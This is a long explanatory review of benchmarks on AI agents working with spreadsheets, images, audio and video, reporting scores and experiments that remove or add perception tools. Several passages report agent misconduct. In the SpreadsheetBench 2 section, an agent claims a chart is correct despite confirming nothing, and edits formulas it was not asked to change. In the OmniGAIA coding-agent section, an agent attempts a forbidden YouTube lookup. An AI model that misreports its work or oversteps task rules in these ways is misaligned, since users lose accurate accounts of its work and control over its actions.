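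Scripts can miss content even in files that consist of text. Singh and colleagues warn their automatic grader about several such gaps, and an agent that reads files with the same software faces them too. For example, a common Python library for Word files keeps the text of tables, headers and text boxes separate from the ordinary paragraphs. A script that prints only the paragraphs of a contract would leave out a fee schedule in a table.

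### What a workbook loses as a flat table

A formula cell in a workbook normally stores both the formula and the result from the last time a spreadsheet program calculated it. For example, cell B2 might contain 100 and cell C2 the formula =B2*1.2, with a stored result of 120. A script can read C2 as 120, which doesn't show that the value depends on B2, or as =B2*1.2, in which case the script has to calculate the number.

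If the script then changes B2 to 200, C2 doesn't update by itself. Depending on the software, the saved file contains either the old 120 or no result until a spreadsheet program recalculates it. The grader's instructions include a warning about the second case. The Python library openpyxl returns nothing for a formula cell without a stored result, and LibreOffice, a free office suite, doesn't always recalculate such cells when it converts a file. An agent that reads only values can therefore see a blank cell where the workbook has a formula for a total.

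Exporting a workbook to CSV removes more. Each CSV file holds one sheet, and a formula that used another sheet becomes a plain number. Charts, pictures, comments and colours disappear. Merged cells cause a less obvious problem, because only the first cell of the block holds the value. If "North" spans four rows, the CSV file has it once, followed by three blanks, and a script that filters for "North" finds one row instead of four.

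*Towards Robust Real-World Spreadsheet Understanding with Multi-Agent Multi-Format Reasoning* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues) criticises earlier methods for treating tables as plain text and overlooking their layout. Many workbooks are also too large for a model to take in at once, so the paper's system reads them in steps.

A picture of a sheet doesn't show the formulas or the rows that a filter hides, and a wide table can run off the edge of the rendered page. An agent may need to read the sheet with a script and also look at a picture of it.

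### What two benchmarks found about workbooks

The 70 tasks in *GDP.xlsx* come from professionals in 13 fields, who wrote each request as they would to a colleague. The files are 58 Excel workbooks and 12 CSV files. The median file has only about 3,600 filled cells, but the professionals seldom tell the agent where to look, and 58 of the 70 requests contain neither "tab" nor "sheet".

In 21 tasks, the answer depends on layout or formatting, such as a font colour, a strikethrough, a comment or a shape drawn over some cells. In 41 tasks, the agent must connect several sheets, and in 50 it must apply rules or conditions. Most tasks combine several of these demands.

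In one public GDP.xlsx task, the agent has to give the location and number of a power cabinet, using an equipment register of about 16,000 cells. The cabinet's label appears only in a diagram pasted onto a sheet, so a search of the cells can't find it. Singh and colleagues classify GDP.xlsx as a benchmark that doesn't depend on vision. That is too sweeping given this task, although text recognition might be enough to read the label.

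Another public task asks for a list of tenancies. Three of them qualify only because the tenant may end the lease early. Those rights are listed on a separate sheet called BreakClauses, where a filter hides one of the three. An agent running Muse Spark 1.3 left out all three tenancies. Conversion to text probably didn't cause the error, since a script that reads the sheet's cells would normally return even the hidden row.

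An attempt passes only if the answer meets every criterion, and more than half of the rubrics require a complete set of items with nothing extra. Gemini 4 Argon passed the most attempts, 38.3%, of the 20 model configurations tested as of September 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 30.3%, and the median was 19.3%. As with GDP.pdf, the tasks come from work that models had already failed at, so pass rates on ordinary workbook questions should be higher.

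While GDP.xlsx tests whether an agent understands a workbook, *SpreadsheetBench 2* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires the agent to edit one. Finance professionals built complete workbooks and then removed cells, inserted errors or specified a chart to make. The 321 tasks have an average of 11.8 sheets and 593.5 cells to change. One tool shows the agent a sheet's contents, including each formula and its value, and another runs commands. No tool shows it images, so the agent has to work entirely from text.

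Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall score in March 2026, at 34.89%. In the three categories other than charts, a task counts as correct only if every cell in the finished workbook matches the experts' version.

| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Required cells correct | Tasks correct |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in a template | 92.0% | 52.6% |
| Completing a financial model | 89.7% | 34.0% |
| Finding and repairing errors | 50.4% | 12.0% |

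Repairing errors is hardest partly because the instructions don't say where the errors are. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 86.6% of the required cells when the error was a wrong plus or minus sign, but only 18.4% when formulas returned an error code. A code such as #REF! means that a formula points to a cell that no longer exists, and the broken link may be several sheets away. In one published example, the code has spread to almost every projected figure in a table of investment returns.

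In an automatic analysis of the agent's failures, the most common causes were inspecting the workbook too little before editing and changing the wrong cells. In one task, the agent had to fill six groups of empty cells in a spreadsheet model of a bank. It wrote formulas from textbook definitions, such as equity divided by the number of shares, but pointed them at the wrong rows and got only 3 of 73 cells right. It also filled some cells that should have stayed empty because other formulas relied on them being empty, and at least one cell then returned an error.

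The task was to correct font colours in a valuation model, where green marked links to other sheets, blue marked typed-in numbers and black marked calculations. The agent used scripts to inspect the colours and understood the convention, but most of its edits were to formulas it hadn't been asked to change. One cell contained −0.3 and needed only a blue font, but the agent changed the number to 0.3 and left the colour as it was.

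In both cases the agent could get the information it needed as text. A better picture of the workbook might have helped, but the immediate problem was how the agent used that information.

Charts are harder to check as text. In one task, the agent had to make a sales chart with separate columns for two years, but the columns overlapped. It tried three times to check the chart by reading the file's contents and confirmed nothing, but it still wrote that the chart was right. The chart met 3 of 23 criteria. An agent with an image viewer could have rendered the chart and seen the overlap.

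Newer models probably do better on this kind of work. On Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026), which tests the building of financial models, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 76.67% in October 2026. *SpreadsheetBench*, an older benchmark by Ma, Zhang and colleagues, uses 912 questions from Excel forums, and its best listed score is 70.48%. The two scores aren't comparable, because the tasks and the marking differ.

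None of these scores measures how much worse an agent performs when it works from text alone. To measure that, a tester needs to run the same agent on the same tasks with and without visual input.

### Removing the image viewer

In 2024, Chen, Li and colleagues reported a simpler check of this kind in *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* They gave models the questions from image benchmarks without the images. The models still answered many correctly, because they could infer the answer from the wording or had learned it in training, so a high score on such questions doesn't prove that a model can interpret images.

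Singh and colleagues ran a similar test on the MKA and GDPval benchmarks, using an agent running Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model. They removed the tool that loads images into the model's view and changed nothing else, so the agent could still extract text from files and use text recognition and image-processing software.

They had designed MKA around files that lose important information as text. Its 200 tasks cover 83 occupations in ten sectors, with 20 tasks each:

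- business, construction, education, engineering and finance
- healthcare, law and government, logistics and mapping, science, and software and data

Professionals with at least five years of experience wrote the tasks. An expert spent three to eight hours on each one, collecting the files, solving the task and writing the rubric. A second expert with the same kind of job then reviewed the task.

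The tasks come with 1,459 input files, of which 43.0% are PDFs, 22.9% images, 10.9% spreadsheets and 10.2% Word documents. The rest are map data, text files, slide decks and CSV files. The list of formats includes no audio or video. Agents mostly have to hand in PDFs, Word documents, slide decks or spreadsheets.

Even in these tasks, looking is often only part of the work. In one public example, the agent assesses a city's rooftops for solar panels. It has to recognise Nottingham from an unlabelled map, which is easiest by looking. It must also combine building outlines with height measurements on a one-metre grid, which is better done with code because the grid is a large table of numbers.

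*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers a broader range of office work, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and a task takes an expert about seven hours on average. The materials include spreadsheets, slide decks, photographs, diagrams, customer support conversations, CAD files, audio and video. The researchers released 220 of the tasks, five from each occupation.

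The table gives the results of removing the viewer. The last two rows are single MKA tasks.

| Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026 | With viewer | Without viewer | Change in number of turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval public subset, all criteria | 88.1% | 88.2% | × 0.95 |
| MKA, all criteria | 71.9% | 67.3% | × 1.28 |
| MKA, climb criteria | 54.3% | 48.4% | × 1.28 |
| Machine part, climb criteria | 76.3% | 63.3% | × 2.4 |
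| Road photographs, climb criteria | 86.7% | 14.3% | × 1.8 |

(For MKA as a whole, the scores without the viewer come from subtracting the reported drops from the model's main scores.)

On GDPval, neither the score nor the effort changed much. Singh and colleagues say this is because the important information is in spreadsheets and machine-readable text.

Without the viewer, the agent's score on MKA's climb criteria fell by 5.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 7.4), compared with 2.0 points on the criteria that earlier models already passed reliably. Its overall score fell by 4.6 points. The agent also wrote 1.40 times as much output and processed 1.85 times as many input tokens, largely because it tried to replace the viewer with code.

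### A machine part and a damaged road

Singh and colleagues describe two MKA tasks in detail. In the first, the agent has to judge whether a workshop can make a metal part with its existing equipment. The part appears only in a drawing stored as pixels. The agent used the viewer to enlarge regions of the drawing and read the dimensions and spacing. In all three runs, it noticed the two features that the verdict depends on.

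Without the viewer, the agent wrote programs to find edges in the drawing. It also printed parts of the picture as patterns of letters and Braille dots to read the shapes as text. It worked out the drawing's scale by measuring the distance between two edges in pixels and matching it to a dimension that text recognition had found.

This worked surprisingly well in one of the two runs, which met 86.2% of all criteria by weight, compared with an average of 88.7% with the viewer. The other run scored 78.7% because the agent missed places where holes were too close to each other or to a wall. Across both runs, the agent used 4.6 times as many input tokens as with the viewer.

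The second task starts from a road-inspection report with photographs. The agent has to find visible damage missing from the inspector's written log, classify it using a manual, and estimate the repair costs in a workbook. With the viewer, the agent found the unlisted potholes by examining the photographs and enlarging parts of them, then matched them to the right category in the manual.

Without the viewer, the agent spent 67 of its 84 tool calls on image processing. It searched for cracks, compared points in the photographs with pictures in the manual, and printed a photograph as shaded characters. One pothole appeared in the printout as a dark cluster, but the agent didn't recognise it. In every run, it concluded that the photographs showed no unlisted damage.

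The score on the climb criteria fell from 86.7% to 14.3%, but the overall score fell only from 96.0% to 64.7%. Without the viewer, the agent could still earn almost two thirds of the marks with a cost estimate that left out the damage it was supposed to find.

The difference between the two tasks makes sense because a program can measure the sharp lines and printed dimensions in a clean drawing. To recognise a pothole, the agent has to distinguish a hollow from a shadow, a stain or a patch of rough asphalt. Singh and colleagues report similar failures on medical scans and photographs of circuit boards. The climb score fell by 34 to 72 points on tasks of this kind.

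### How much does the experiment prove?

The results suggest that Gemini 4 Carbon can do most of this work from text and code, but not the parts that depend on photographs or medical images. Even on a benchmark designed to require vision, its climb score without the viewer was about nine tenths of its score with it.

The average drop of 5.9 points is modest, but it could come from large losses on a few tasks. If about 17 to 35 of the 200 tasks each lost between 34 and 72 points and the others lost nothing, the average drop would be the same. Someone who inspects roads therefore can't tell much from the average about how the agent would perform for them.

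The drop also doesn't measure the share of the work that requires vision. Even with the viewer, the agent failed almost half of the climb criteria by weight. If it failed a criterion because it misread a detail it could see, removing the viewer couldn't lower its score on that criterion. The drop could be larger for a model with better vision.

The sandbox's internet access could also have made the drop smaller, because the agent may have found information online that it would otherwise have had to read from an image. Vision would then appear less important than it is. Singh and colleagues tested only one model this way, and they acknowledge that others may rely on vision more or less than it does. The confidence intervals account for the choice of tasks but not for variation between runs, which can be considerable, as the machine-part task shows.

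Google DeepMind also has an interest in the result, since it makes both the benchmark and the model. Its researchers needed to show that MKA tests something existing benchmarks miss, and they credit Gemini Carbon itself with helping to design the benchmark and analyse the results. They used an OpenAI model as the grader and an outside company's harness, which reduces the risk of bias. However, the main benchmark's tasks are private, so most outsiders can't repeat the full experiment.

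The GDPval result needs more caution than the MKA result. Singh and colleagues write that removing the viewer leaves the score "on GDPval" unchanged, but they used only the public subset, leaving 1,100 tasks untested. The public tasks have at most 17 reference files each, while some of the untested tasks have many more, up to 38. The viewer also handles only still images, so the experiment can't show whether tasks with recordings depend on sound.

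Some tasks in the public subset may be affected even though the average is unchanged. The confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 0.62 points to a gain of 0.78. If 13 of the 220 tasks had each lost ten points while the others stayed the same, the average would have fallen by 0.59 points, still within that interval.

An earlier experiment by Patwardhan and colleagues suggests that inspecting files visually can matter on GDPval in ways the unchanged score may not capture. They instructed GPT-5 to check its work more carefully, partly by rendering its files as images. The agent then inspected its files visually in 97% of runs, up from 15%. Serious formatting errors in its PowerPoint files fell from 86% to 64%, and its win rate against human work rose by five percentage points.

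The same instructions also told GPT-5 to avoid unusual characters and to write less, so looking may not account for the whole improvement. Gemini 4 Carbon is also a much newer model and may make fewer layout mistakes in the first place. But the two experiments used different kinds of grading. Patwardhan and colleagues had experts compare whole deliverables, and the experts often considered style and appearance. Singh and colleagues used a rubric and present the unchanged score as a finding about the deliverables' "analytical quality". Two reports with the same correct figures could score equally well on such a rubric even if text ran off the page in one of them.

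## What changes when the evidence is in sound or video?

Gemini 4 Carbon lost only 4.6 points on MKA without its image viewer, but MKA's files include no recordings. Recordings are harder than pages to replace with text, because the evidence may lie in how something sounds, how it moves or exactly when it happens. In MMTB, an agent completed about three times as many tasks when it could hear and watch the files directly. But on OmniGAIA, an agent without either ability beat one of the best models that have both. Differences between the tasks explain part of this contrast, and the time limits probably explain some of the rest.

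### How a model takes in an hour of video

Even a model with native perception normally gets a video as sampled frames and a soundtrack. The provider's software turns each frame and each second of sound into a fixed number of tokens and adds timestamps so the model can refer to a particular moment.

Google's *Media resolution* gives the rates for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models. A frame takes 70 tokens at the default setting, and a second of sound takes 25. At the usual one frame per second, an hour of video comes to

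3,600 × (70 + 25) = 342,000 tokens.

The high setting, which Google recommends for reading small text in the picture, uses 280 tokens per frame, or about 1.1 million for an hour of video. An hour of sound alone takes 90,000 tokens.

Google's pages give different token rates for video. *Understand and count tokens* gives 263 tokens per second, or about 947,000 for an hour, while Google's video guide puts the default at roughly 100 per second. According to the guide, a model with a one-million-token context window can process up to three hours of video at the default setting, or one hour at the high setting.

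A transcript uses far fewer tokens than video. At an assumed 150 words a minute, an hour of speech is 9,000 words, or between 11,000 and 15,000 tokens by Google's rule of thumb. An agent could read transcripts of about 25 hours of speech with the tokens that one hour of video uses.

Google says that letting a Gemini Flash model choose which parts of a long video to load cuts token use by up to 88%, which would bring an hour of video down to about 41,000 tokens. But the model then has to guess where in the video the evidence is, much as an agent has to guess which files in a large folder to open.

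### What transcripts and still frames leave out

Suppose a casting director has five recordings of an actor speaking the same line and wants the angriest one. All five transcripts are identical, so an agent that reads only transcripts can only guess. Other software can recover some of the information missing from a transcript or a set of video stills, but the agent has to decide to use that software.

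| In the recording | In an ordinary transcript or set of stills | Software that can recover part of it |
|---|---|---|
| Tone of voice | Missing | Measurements of pitch and loudness |
| Who is speaking | Often missing | Programs that separate speakers |
| Music and noises | Mostly missing | Measurements of pitch and tempo, pictures of the sound |
| Exact timing | Approximate | Measurements of the sound level |
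| Motion | Missing within each still | More frames, measurements of change between them |

A program that separates speakers typically labels them "speaker 1" and "speaker 2". The agent still has to work out which person on the screen each label refers to.

Still frames taken from a video can miss short events. If a warning light flashes for a fifth of a second at a random moment, an agent that extracts one frame per second has a one-in-five chance of catching it. A single frame also doesn't show the direction of movement, such as whether a half-open door is opening or closing.

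A model that takes video directly can still miss brief events, because it usually gets only one frame per second. Google warns that fast action can lose detail at that rate, and lets users raise it. For precise timing, conversion can give an agent better evidence than watching the video, because a script can extract every frame from a two-second stretch and measure when a sound starts to within a few milliseconds.

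### Paid media work with a ten-minute limit

To build *MMTB* (MultiMedia-TerminalBench), researchers at the South Korean university POSTECH and their colleagues collected 163 descriptions of paid work, mostly listings on the freelance sites Upwork and Fiverr. They turned these into tasks using freely licensed or synthetic recordings, then removed those that had shortcuts or that simple agents solved easily, leaving 105. In one task, the agent has to combine three videos and a sound file into one edited clip. In others, it has to give feedback on a musician's performance, correct subtitles, or list the decisions made in a recorded meeting.

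The tasks come with 536 media files and just under seven hours of sound and video. The median task has 80 seconds of it, and the longest has 49 minutes. The agent has ten minutes to save its result, and a program then checks the file against a pass mark set for that task.

The researchers ran the reverse of the image-viewer experiment. They took a harness with only a command line and added tools that pass images, sound or video directly to the model. All the agents could also use ordinary software for transcription, text recognition and frame extraction.

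| What Gemini 3.1 Pro takes in directly, besides text (spring 2026) | Tasks completed | Average partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 12.4% | 16.2% |
| Images | 10.5% | 15.9% |
| Sound | 25.7% | 34.9% |
| Video | 28.6% | 39.5% |
| Sound and video | 27.6% | 40.8% |
| Images and sound | 33.3% | 40.6% |
| Images and video | 33.3% | 43.2% |
| All three | 32.4% | 42.6% |
| All three, with irrelevant tools hidden | 37.1% | 46.9% |

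The image viewer alone made no useful difference, since 12.4% and 10.5% are only two tasks apart (13 and 11). Access to sound or video at least doubled the number of completed tasks. The model and the rest of the harness stayed the same, so this is good evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro needs native perception for many of these tasks, at least with a ten-minute limit.

The evidence that it needs all three tools is much weaker. Without the step that hides irrelevant tools, the agent with all three did no better than the agents with an image tool and either a sound or a video tool. Gemini also normally processes a video's soundtrack, so the agents with a video tool could probably hear as well as see. Each setup ran only once. With 105 tasks, a score of 37.1% has a margin of error of about nine points, so the differences among the higher scores may be due to chance.

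Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and smaller model, completed 6.7% of the tasks with text tools and 22.9% with either video alone or everything.

The researchers also tested Codex CLI, the command-line version of Codex, with GPT-5.2. It can view images but has to convert sound and video. It completed 16.2% of the tasks, as did Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The number of completed tasks depended a good deal on the kind of work:

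| Kind of work | Number of tasks | Gemini 3.1 Pro, text tools | Gemini 3.1 Pro, all tools | Codex CLI, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media production | 40 | 5 | 12 | 9 |
| Performance and coaching | 23 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Business and compliance | 23 | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| Personal and education | 13 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Operations and research | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Codex came closest in media production, where many tasks are edits that a script can carry out. It completed none of the coaching tasks, in which the agent judges an actor, a musician or a language learner. It also failed all 13 tasks that depend on tone of voice.

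Some kinds of sound were still hard when the model could hear the file directly. With all the tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed only two of the 11 tasks that involve music. On the 13 tasks that depend on recognising a speaker, its average partial score rose from 21.0% with text tools to 50.1% with all the tools.

Agents completed fewer tasks when the recordings were longer. Across 11 combinations of model and harness, they completed 28.7% of tasks in the quarter with the shortest recordings (42 seconds or less) and 11.6% in the quarter with the longest (a median of five minutes). The number of files in a task made no comparable difference.

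These low scores don't show that the work is hard for people. The researchers tested no human experts, partly because an editor would normally use a program with a timeline, such as Premiere, rather than type commands. They also removed tasks that were easy for simple agents, which lowered the scores.

### Why more tools can make an agent worse

Before each run, the full MMTB harness scans the folder for file types. It offers the model the listening tool only if it finds a sound file and the watching tool only if it finds a video. The scan doesn't read the instructions, so it can't reveal anything about the answer. Choosing tools this way raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 32.4% to 37.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.1% to 22.9%.

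The researchers closely examined three runs without this step, all with folders that contained videos but no separate sound file. In each run, the agent watched a video, then extracted the soundtrack and listened to it again. In two runs it used up its time this way and never wrote the required file. In the third it corrected some subtitles but left them 0.7 seconds off. When the harness hid the listening tool, the agent finished all three tasks, with scores of 1.00, 0.96 and 0.60.

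Three selected runs can't show how common this problem is, and the overall gain is only five or six tasks per model, though it appeared with both models. With a longer time limit, the second round of listening might have done no harm, or even caught some mistakes.

### What conversion costs

The researchers also compared the cost of running agents with and without native perception. They included only tasks that both the full agent and a more limited one completed, and in which the limited agent used software to make up for a missing tool. The limited agents' runs cost 1.6 to 7.7 times as much on average, depending on which tools were missing. The most expensive run cost 42 times as much as the same task with native perception.

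A few very expensive runs account for a large part of these averages. Over seven tasks, the agent with only text tools cost an average of 4.1 times as much as native perception, but one task cost 26 times as much, so the other six must have averaged about 0.4 times. Conversion was usually cheap when it worked the first time and sometimes very expensive when the agent had to keep trying.

The comparison leaves out the tasks that the limited agents failed, including those where they ran out of time, so it omits some of what a user would pay for. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average run cost $0.77 with text tools and $1.23 with all the tools. But the agent with text tools completed only a third as many tasks, so each completed task cost about $6.20, compared with about $3.30 for the agent with all the tools.

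### Two agents that fail in different ways

The Gemini 3.1 Pro agent with all the tools and Codex CLI with GPT-5.2 often succeeded on different tasks. Of the 105 tasks, both agents completed 11, only the Gemini agent completed 28, only Codex completed six, and neither completed 60.

The tasks that only Codex completed include repairing a recording whose sound and picture are out of sync, reducing a constant hum, and turning a photograph of a page into text. Standard software can do most of this work once the agent has chosen the right program. The tasks that only the Gemini agent completed often require matching speech or the source of a noise with what is on the screen. In one, the agent has to check whether the speech from a screen reader, a program that reads a display aloud, matches the selected item. Codex transcribed the sound and used text recognition on the frames, but ran out of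 time on this task.

One task that neither agent completed was to transcribe a podcast with two speakers. The Gemini agent recognised the speakers but didn't mark precisely enough where one stopped and the other started. Codex spent its ten minutes trying to set up software to tell the speakers apart.

The researchers then assigned each failed run one main cause. In the largest category for the Gemini agent, 47% of its 66 failures, the agent had the evidence it needed but drew the wrong conclusion or wrote the wrong content. Another 24% came from tools that failed or took too long to install or run. Codex had much more trouble with its tools. In 39% of its 88 failures, it ran out of time while installing or running them.

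The researchers attribute about 47% of Codex's failures to tool problems, but this figure isn't directly comparable with the Gemini agent's 24% because it includes results that were of the right kind but not precise enough, which the 24% excludes. Even so, timeouts alone accounted for a larger share of Codex's failures than all the listed tool problems combined did for the Gemini agent.

The audit doesn't prove that native perception would have fixed Codex's problems, because the two agents differ in both model and harness. The ten-minute limit also makes slow tools look worse than they would in most offices. The researchers didn't test a longer limit, but they expect that it would eliminate some of the timeouts and that errors caused by information lost in conversion would remain.

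### When the recording contains a fact to look up

*OmniGAIA* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) contains 360 tasks that combine recordings with web searches and sometimes calculations. The agent gets either a video with sound, or a picture and a separate sound recording, and must give a short answer. Models generated the questions from descriptions of the media and replaced some names with vaguer terms, so the agent has to work out what those terms refer to. Three graduate students then checked each question and answer.

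In one example, the agent gets a photograph of a campus tour sign and an audio guide to a sports facility in Texas. It has to find the distance between the places they describe, which is 169 km. The agent has to listen carefully to the words, but it doesn't need the speaker's tone or the exact time the name comes up.

In the original tests, Gemini 3 Pro answered 62.5% of the questions correctly, including 78.7% of the easy ones and 38.5% of the hard ones. Qwen3-Omni, the best existing open model tested, answered 13.3% correctly. Gemini 3 Pro's most common type of error was ineffective use of tools, at 35.3%. Visual, audio and reasoning errors were each at about 15%, and one attempt could contain several types of error.

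Li and colleagues also replaced some of Gemini 3 Flash's native perception with a tool. The tool was another call to Gemini 3 Flash, which processed the recording or picture and returned text.

| How Gemini 3 Flash gets the evidence | Correct answers | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Everything directly | 51.7% | 4.4 |
| Sound through a tool | 50.0% | 7.6 |
| Pictures and video through a tool | 43.3% | 6.8 |
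| Everything through tools | 46.4% | 9.4 |

The model gave only about six fewer correct answers out of 360 when the sound came through a tool, which may be chance. Its score dropped more when the pictures and video came through a tool. But it scored slightly higher when everything came through tools than when only the pictures and video did, so small differences between these scores mean little.

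Li and colleagues conclude that capable agents should use native perception. Every alternative took more tool calls, which supports their conclusion as far as effort is concerned. The results don't show that a transcript would have done as well as the tool, because the tool was a strong model that could detect tone and music and answer a specific request.

### Coding agents that can't hear

In *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested agents such as Codex and Claude Code on OmniGAIA and three other question sets. These agents can view images but have to transcribe sound and extract frames from video. They worked in a sandbox with internet access and could install any software they needed.

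One agent working on the question about the sports facility first tried a speech recognition service, which returned nothing intelligible. It then tried to find the original clip on YouTube, which was against the rules. Finally, it installed Whisper, a free transcription program, which gave it the name of a gym in Plano, and it calculated the correct distance.

The table compares Gemini 3.1 Pro, which takes in everything directly, with GPT-5.4 in Codex. "High" and "highest" refer to how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

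| Correct answers, June 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4, highest | GPT-5.4, high | GPT-5.4, high, no images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGAIA (facts and web searches) | 66.1% | 75.0% | 61.4% | 64.4% |
| SocialOmni, first level (people and their identity) | 90.0% | 75.0% | 72.0% | 74.0% |
| LVOmniBench (long videos) | 69.0% | 57.0% | 58.0% | 41.0% |
| VideoZeroBench (difficult video questions) | 17.6% | 27.6% | 27.2% | 19.0% |

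Codex leads on OmniGAIA but trails badly on SocialOmni and on long videos. However, the coding agent was ahead on VideoZeroBench, even though the questions there are about video.

The last column shows how little OmniGAIA depends on vision. GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher on OmniGAIA when it couldn't load images, but the same restriction lowered its score on the long videos by 17 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that many tasks in tests of this kind require only text or shallow perception, such as reading a word off a sign.

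On OmniGAIA, GPT-5.4's score also rose with reasoning effort, from 55.0% at the lowest level to 75.0% at the highest, with the same perceptual abilities and harness. In another experiment, a coding agent's score rose from 61.4% to 76.7% after the researchers gave it written advice on handling media files, drawn from the logs of earlier runs. Each gain is larger than the gap between Codex and Gemini, so comparing those two can't show whether native perception is better.

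The harness can matter as much for models that process audio and video directly. Chen and colleagues report that Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scored 38.7% on OmniGAIA, while the leaderboard that Li and colleagues maintain lists it at 57.2%.

Chen and colleagues found that the coding agents used far fewer tokens than the models that took in whole recordings. This seems to contradict the costs in MMTB, but the length of the recordings probably explains much of the difference. At Google's default rate, a model uses about 7,600 tokens to process all 80 seconds of recording in a median MMTB task, and an agent can easily use more than that converting the recording. The longest OmniGAIA video, at 39 minutes, would take about 223,000 tokens, but its transcript would take a small fraction of that.

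An agent that answers questions about recordings well may still be poor at working on them. Chen and colleagues also built TerminalBench-O, a set of 50 tasks such as editing videos and checking collections of images. The best agent, GPT-5.5 in Codex, completed 24% of the tasks.

### Evidence spread through a video

OmniGAIA mixes perception with web searches, so a wrong answer may have nothing to do with the recording. *Agentic Active Omni-Modal Perception for Multi-Hop Audio-Visual Reasoning* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced MOV-Bench, in which all the evidence for a question is in a single video. Its 519 multiple-choice questions require the model to connect two to four pieces of evidence from different moments, some in the picture and others in the sound. For example, the model may have to see which compound someone puts on a computer chip and connect it with a remark made elsewhere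 in the video.

Qwen3.5-Plus, another Alibaba model, generated 2,240 candidate questions. The researchers removed those that a model could answer without the video and then checked the rest by hand. The videos last four minutes on average.

Even models that process audio and video directly had trouble. Qwen3-Omni-Thinking had the best score, 55.5%, when it took in the whole video at once, but it correctly answered 44.2% of the questions that need four pieces of evidence. A related model, Qwen3-Omni-Instruct, scored 62.4% on short videos and 45.5% on those longer than five minutes.

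Xu and colleagues then built an agent around the same models. It first makes a written index of the video, with a summary, keywords and notes on the sound and picture for each segment. One part then chooses which segments to look at, a second checks whether the evidence is sufficient, and a third gives the answer. With Qwen3-Omni-Instruct, the agent raised the score on long videos from 45.5% to 60.9%, but on short ones only from 62.4% to 64.6%. The larger gain on long videos would be expected if the model's main difficulty with them was finding the right moment.

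Active searching doesn't always help, however. Two existing video agents using Qwen3-Omni-Instruct scored 38.3% and 35.3%, well below the 52.8% the model reached by taking in the whole video once. The researchers' own agent gained nothing from more than three rounds of searching. They think later rounds mostly added irrelevant segments.

In Xu and colleagues' experiment on long videos, using a stronger model to interpret the evidence and answer helped more than using it to find the right segments. With a small model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, in every role, the agent scored 41.3%. Using the stronger model to choose and check segments raised the score to 48.7%, and using it to give the answer raised the score to 58.2%. These results conflict with the paper's argument that success is largely decided before the final reasoning begins, when the agent chooses what to look at.

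MOV-Bench provides little evidence about office work or the best current models. It tested only open models, and its multiple-choice questions don't require the agent to produce anything beyond an answer. The researchers checked the questions themselves and don't report how well other people score on them.

### Results with models of autumn 2026

The published results for MMTB and OmniGAIA don't cover the latest models. *MultiMedia-TerminalBench* (2026), the project page for MMTB, lists only models from the spring. The newest entry on the OmniGAIA leaderboard is from April, when a system called Orchestra-o1, running GPT-5, scored 72.8%.

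The newer benchmark *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026), published in November, has 300 tasks on 20 imitation web services, including a video site, a music service and a team chat. Of these tasks, 79 require sound or video. In one, the agent has to find out whether a video about winter cycling is filmed from a first-person point of view. In another, it must send a colleague a rock song suitable for someone going through a breakup.

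The benchmark gives agents tools to request a transcript of a recording or evenly spaced frames from it. If an agent's model can process audio or video directly, the agent can also use a separate tool to listen to or watch a chosen part.

Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 tied for the best overall score at 62.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the listening and watching tools but ran in a simpler harness, scored 30.3%. Each score is the percentage of tasks completed, and Kerboua and colleagues count a task as complete only if the agent meets every criterion.

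The newer agents are much better at the benchmark as a whole, but these totals don't show that they have caught up on tasks with sound or video. A score of 62.3% means 187 tasks solved, and 221 of the tasks involve neither sound nor video, so an agent could reach that score without solving any that do.

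## How must evidence from different kinds of file be combined?

An agent can find the right files, read them correctly and still have facts that don't fit together. One file may give a fund's name in Chinese and another in English, a rule may use 5% where the data have 0.0598, or two documents may give different totals for the same month. In the main 2026 test of this ability, agents scored lower on tasks that need several kinds of file, but the scores don't show how much of the drop comes from combining them.

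### Matching, applying rules and settling conflicts

The agent first has to work out which records belong together. If two files use the same customer numbers, a script can match the records exactly. If one file has "Northgate Ltd" and the other has "Northgate Holdings", the agent has to decide whether they are the same company. A wrong decision often produces no error message. A script that joins two tables by name can drop every record without a match, or count a sale twice if a name appears twice.

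The values also have to mean the same thing. Guo and colleagues note that evidence in workplace documents often differs in wording, definitions, units and time conventions. One file's "2023" might be a calendar year and another's a financial year ending in March. A difference in units can be easy to fix, for example by multiplying a column by a thousand, but the agent has to notice it first.

To apply a rule from one file to data in another, the agent has to turn the rule into an exact condition, with the right column, period and direction of comparison. It also has to know whether a value exactly at the limit counts. If two sources still disagree after the agent has matched names and converted units, it needs a reason to prefer one of them, or it has to report the disagreement.

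### A fund question, row by row

*DataSpace* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its tests with a question about investment funds. The agent has to list the funds that beat the 2023 benchmark for their category and also triggered a loss alert. A video explains the alert rule, a long PDF contains the category benchmarks, and a database holds each fund's daily price per unit.

The alert depends on drawdown, which is how far a price has fallen from its highest point so far. If P is the price on a given day and M is the highest price up to and including that day, then

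drawdown = P / M − 1.

The maximum drawdown is the most negative value over the whole period. A fund can end the year with a gain and still have a large drawdown, because it may have risen a long way before it fell.

The table includes the two funds from the published answer, with prices invented to fit their returns and drawdowns. Funds A and B and the alert cutoff (a drawdown of 10% or more) are also invented.

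| Fund and category | Last price of 2022 | Peak in 2023 | Lowest price after the peak | Last price of 2023 | Return | Benchmark | Maximum drawdown |
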